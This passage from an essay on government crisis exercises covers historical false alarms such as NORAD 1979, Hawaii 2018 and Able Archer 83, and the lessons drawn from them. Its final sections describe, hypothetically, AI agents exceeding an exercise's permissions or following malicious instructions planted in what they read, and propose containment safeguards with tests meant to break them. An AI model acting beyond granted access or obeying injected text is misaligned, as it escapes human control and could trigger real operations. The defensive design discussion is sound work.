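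There is little public evidence that these arrangements have improved decisions, and challengers can be wrong too. In 1976 a group of outside experts called Team B criticised the CIA's estimates of Soviet military power as too mild. The CIA revised its estimates, but several of Team B's more alarming claims later proved exaggerated. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans produced its own reading of the intelligence. Its head said it was healthy to criticise the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin said the office had manipulated intelligence to support the administration's preferred policy. A challenger should therefore have to produce evidence, as the original adviser does.

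Training can also make people overconfident. Analysts who have taken a course on AI may assume they would notice an error and stop looking for one. This effect is plausible but has not been measured. It is consistent with Horowitz and Kahn's survey, in which people who knew a little about AI deferred to it more than complete novices did.

The grid committee could widen the rule it wrote in its debrief so that any member, not only the chair, can ask someone to read out a source. The chair couldn't refuse, and the minutes would record the question and the answer. To test the rule, the organisers could give the liaison official an objection that turns out to be mistaken. If the others are visibly annoyed with her, she may not raise her next objection, which could be about the software update.

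### A wargaming office that can require attendance

In *Midway to Milliseconds*, an article on AI and wargaming, Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to create and fund a crisis simulation centre in the Pentagon to improve American wargaming. A "Wargaming Czar" reporting directly to the secretary would lead the centre. It would standardise data, measure whether games work and report every year on lessons learned. It would also have the power to require senior decision-makers to take part.

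The proposal on data is the strongest part because GAO found that some results were not recorded or shared. An office could fix much of this by requiring every team to file a report in one place, without changing how anyone runs a game.

Compulsory attendance would be of limited use because the secretary can order generals and undersecretaries to attend, but not the president or the secretary of state, who would decide whether to retaliate. The proposal seems to allow for this, since the centre would only "facilitate" participation by the National Security Council. Officials who attend under orders could also answer messages instead of taking part. It might be enough for each game's report to list who was invited, who came and who sent a substitute. The list would take almost no effort to compile and would show whether attendance was improving.

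*Midway to Milliseconds* also argues from history. Between the world wars, American naval officers used wargames to explore how aircraft carriers could fight, and the article presents the victory at Midway in 1942 as a result. The games may well have helped, but American codebreakers had also learned where the Japanese fleet was going, so it is hard to say how much the games contributed.

The Japanese navy held a wargame before the Battle of Midway. Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval aviator whose recollections historians treat with caution, wrote that Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki cut the number of American bomb hits in the game from nine to three, and that a carrier lost in the game later reappeared. A powerful central office could overrule inconvenient results in the same way. It could also teach every service the same mistaken view of an opponent, although it would be better able than separate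 teams to notice when games contradict one another.

### From a lesson to a changed procedure

Even when ministers attend, their government may not act on the lessons. In October 2016, British ministers took part in Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed the response to an influenza pandemic. The UK government's exercise report, *Annex B*, describes four simulated COBR meetings over three days. According to the UK government's *Annex A*, the government accepted all of the exercise's recommendations, and "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". The Covid-19 Inquiry nevertheless found that the government received a warning in 2016 that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, and did not learn the lessons before Covid-19 arrived.

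Both statements could be true, because an official can take an action forward by calling a meeting about it. The Inquiry also criticised Britain for planning only for influenza. A department that fixed every problem that an influenza exercise revealed could still have been unable to test and trace people with a new coronavirus.

As well as an owner and a deadline, a lesson therefore needs a retest, preferably in a different scenario. Take the health minister's out-of-date fuel figures. "Improve fuel reporting" would be a useless action point because nobody could say when it was finished. A better one would go through these steps:

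1. State the new procedure. Once a blackout has lasted thirty minutes, every affected hospital reports its fuel each hour.
2. Name an owner who has the authority and budget to introduce it, such as the health ministry's head of emergency planning. Record the post as well as the person, in case that person changes jobs.
3. Set a deadline, say eight weeks, and tell the minister if the owner misses it.
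4. Retest the procedure. Somebody who didn't write it telephones five hospitals at an awkward hour and asks for the figure.
5. In the next exercise, about contaminated water, check the age of every figure the ministers act on. If they again use old data without noticing, the problem goes back on the list.

The fourth step shows whether the new procedure works, and the fifth shows whether the committee learned anything that applies beyond fuel. Funding also matters. In the Lords debate on Pegasus, Lord Scriven said that the local bodies responsible for emergencies were clearer about their roles but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

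### Two drills that people took for real attacks

Exercises with real equipment are useful for testing procedures, but they are also easier to mistake for a real crisis.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, says they showed 1,400 missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training scenario tape into an operational computer.

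Accounts of the response differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that crews of land-based nuclear missiles went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* relays an American diplomatic account from the time, which says that the air-defence planes that took off carried no nuclear weapons and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. Diplomats had an obvious reason to make the incident sound minor. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) states that the false warnings of 1979–80 led to alert actions by strategic forces, but it refers to several incidents, so it doesn't settle what happened that day. The accounts agree that checks exposed the error within about six minutes.

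According to an Archive page, the November warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned it was false. This well-known story may belong to a different incident, because the Archive's later material links an overnight alarm to June 1980.

Afterwards, NORAD made sure that training tapes couldn't run on the main system. That removed one cause of false warnings, but worn-out computer chips produced more. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter to be prepared for another false alert and said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

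On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency meant to hold an internal missile drill. At 8:07 it instead sent the public an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, ending with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018) reports that a supervisor had played a recorded script, and that the employee who sent the alert believed the emergency was real while other workers understood that it was an exercise. The script included the phrase "this is not a drill".

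The FCC, the American communications regulator, blamed human error and inadequate safeguards in its final report, *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (April 2018), according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The Hawaii agency took 13 minutes to deny the threat publicly, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. Staff had realised the mistake very quickly, according to earlier FCC testimony. An exercise therefore also needs a prepared message to retract a false alarm.

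The FCC sensibly advised agencies not to say "this is not a drill" in drills, but somebody will eventually mishear an instruction anyway. If the employee had practised on a terminal that couldn't reach the public, nobody would have received the alert, even if he believed the emergency was real.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. The 1983 exercise began on 7 November, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. The participants knew it was an exercise, but the Soviet Union had to judge from outside whether it was one.

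That year NATO practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, including consultations with teams in Washington and London. Some participants also mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes". The National Security Archive points out that these features matched what Soviet intelligence had listed as possible signs of preparation for a nuclear attack.

The Soviet Union flew more intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, published by the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch, quotes Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe. He wrote that photographs taken on 9 November showed fully armed Soviet fighters on air-defence alert at an East German base.

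Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret 1990 report by the president's intelligence advisory board, which concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Agency called the episode the most dangerous confrontation since the Cuban missile crisis, according to the Archive's description of a book by Nate Jones, who takes the danger seriously. But a 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses archives from the former Eastern bloc to argue that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to war.

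There is good evidence that Soviet forces took precautions, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Armed forces often raise their readiness when a rival rehearses a war, so the precautions alone don't show that anyone was about to fire. Written records may also reveal little about what a few leaders privately feared. The 1990 report's "may have" seems to be about the strongest wording the evidence supports.

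Organisers can take precautions without settling this dispute. A government can announce a large exercise in advance, avoid a week when relations are already tense, and stay in contact with the state most likely to be alarmed. The House members' Taiwan game began with the same problem from the other side, as players tried to work out whether a Chinese exercise was really an exercise. The grid exercise involves no visible troop movements, but a leaked document saying that ministers had planned a cyberattack on a named country could still cause trouble.

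### When a fictional report loses its label

An October 2026 article in Eurasia Review argues that AI tools could create a new way for exercise material to enter real operations. Its example is a fictional missile strike in a multinational exercise. One AI assistant summarises the event, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background and recommends an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way, and an officer then receives three consistent reports that all come from one invented event. The grid committee faced a similar problem when "three sources" turned out to be copies of the decision aid's first alert.

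The article describes this as hypothetical and reports no case of it. It discusses two recent exercises: a US Army test of AI planning tools with British and Polish partners, and NATO's Steadfast Duel 2026, which had about 8,000 participants. Neither exercise's announcement reported a breach caused by AI.

Even fairly reliable tools could often lose the labels on fictional reports. If, for illustration, each of the three assistants kept the label 95% of the time, about 14% of fictional reports would end up without it. Summaries do drop qualifications, as the grid aid's summary did when it left out the possibility of a failed update. A missing label does no harm, though, if exercise files can't reach the live system.

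An AI agent could also act directly outside an exercise if it had access to live messaging, operational passwords or equipment controls. Instructing it to act only within the exercise would not reliably prevent this, because it might make a mistake or follow malicious instructions in something it reads. The live systems themselves therefore have to reject the agent's requests.

### Safeguards and how to test them

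The article recommends labels that stay attached to exercise material, limited permissions that expire, and tests that deliberately try to break the separation. The grid exercise needs little of this while it uses printed sheets. If the organisers moved it onto the ministry's computers, they could adapt the safeguards like this:

| Safeguard | In the grid exercise | A test that tries to break it |
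|---|---|---|
| Persistent label | Every page and file carries the word "exercise", and software copies the label into anything made from them | Have a language model summarise a sheet, then summarise the summary, and see whether the label survives |
| Separate credentials | Accounts for the exercise can reach its own staff, but not the real grid, the public alert system or the press | Send a simulated order to disconnect the power cable towards a copy of the real control system |
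| Expiry | All exercise accounts stop working at minute 120 | Try to log in at minute 125 and again the next morning |
| Check on arrival | The real duty officer treats a report with no traceable source as unconfirmed and calls the supposed sender | Remove the label from a fictional report and see what the duty officer does with it |

The last test could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Organisers should run it on a copy of the live system, with someone who can stop it immediately sitting beside the duty officer. In each test, they should record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether other software carried on after the first agent stopped, and how long staff took to regain control.

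When an exercise has to use real equipment, each permission should specify the effects it allows, who is responsible and when it expires. Turning a rehearsed plan into a real order should require a separate decision by someone with the authority to make it.

Eurasia Review suggests letting organisers make the scenario as difficult as they like and limiting only what its outputs can authorise outside the exercise. This is a response to the objection that too many controls would make exercises slow and artificial. It seems right for ministers, who can still find a decision hard when the page is marked "exercise".

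Labels can cause the opposite mistake if people dismiss a real emergency as part of the exercise. On 11 September 2001, the air-defence staff responsible for the north-eastern United States had an exercise under way when civilian controllers reported a hijacking. The staff asked whether it was "real-world or exercise". The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise did not harm the military response and that the extra staff on duty for it had, if anything, sped up the response.

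The grid exercise should therefore have a phrase that people use only for real events, such as "real emergency". If anyone says it, play stops and the controller confirms the report by calling a number outside the exercise. Before the ministers leave the room, a staff member collects every sheet, so that nobody still has a page blaming a hostile state if a real blackout happens.
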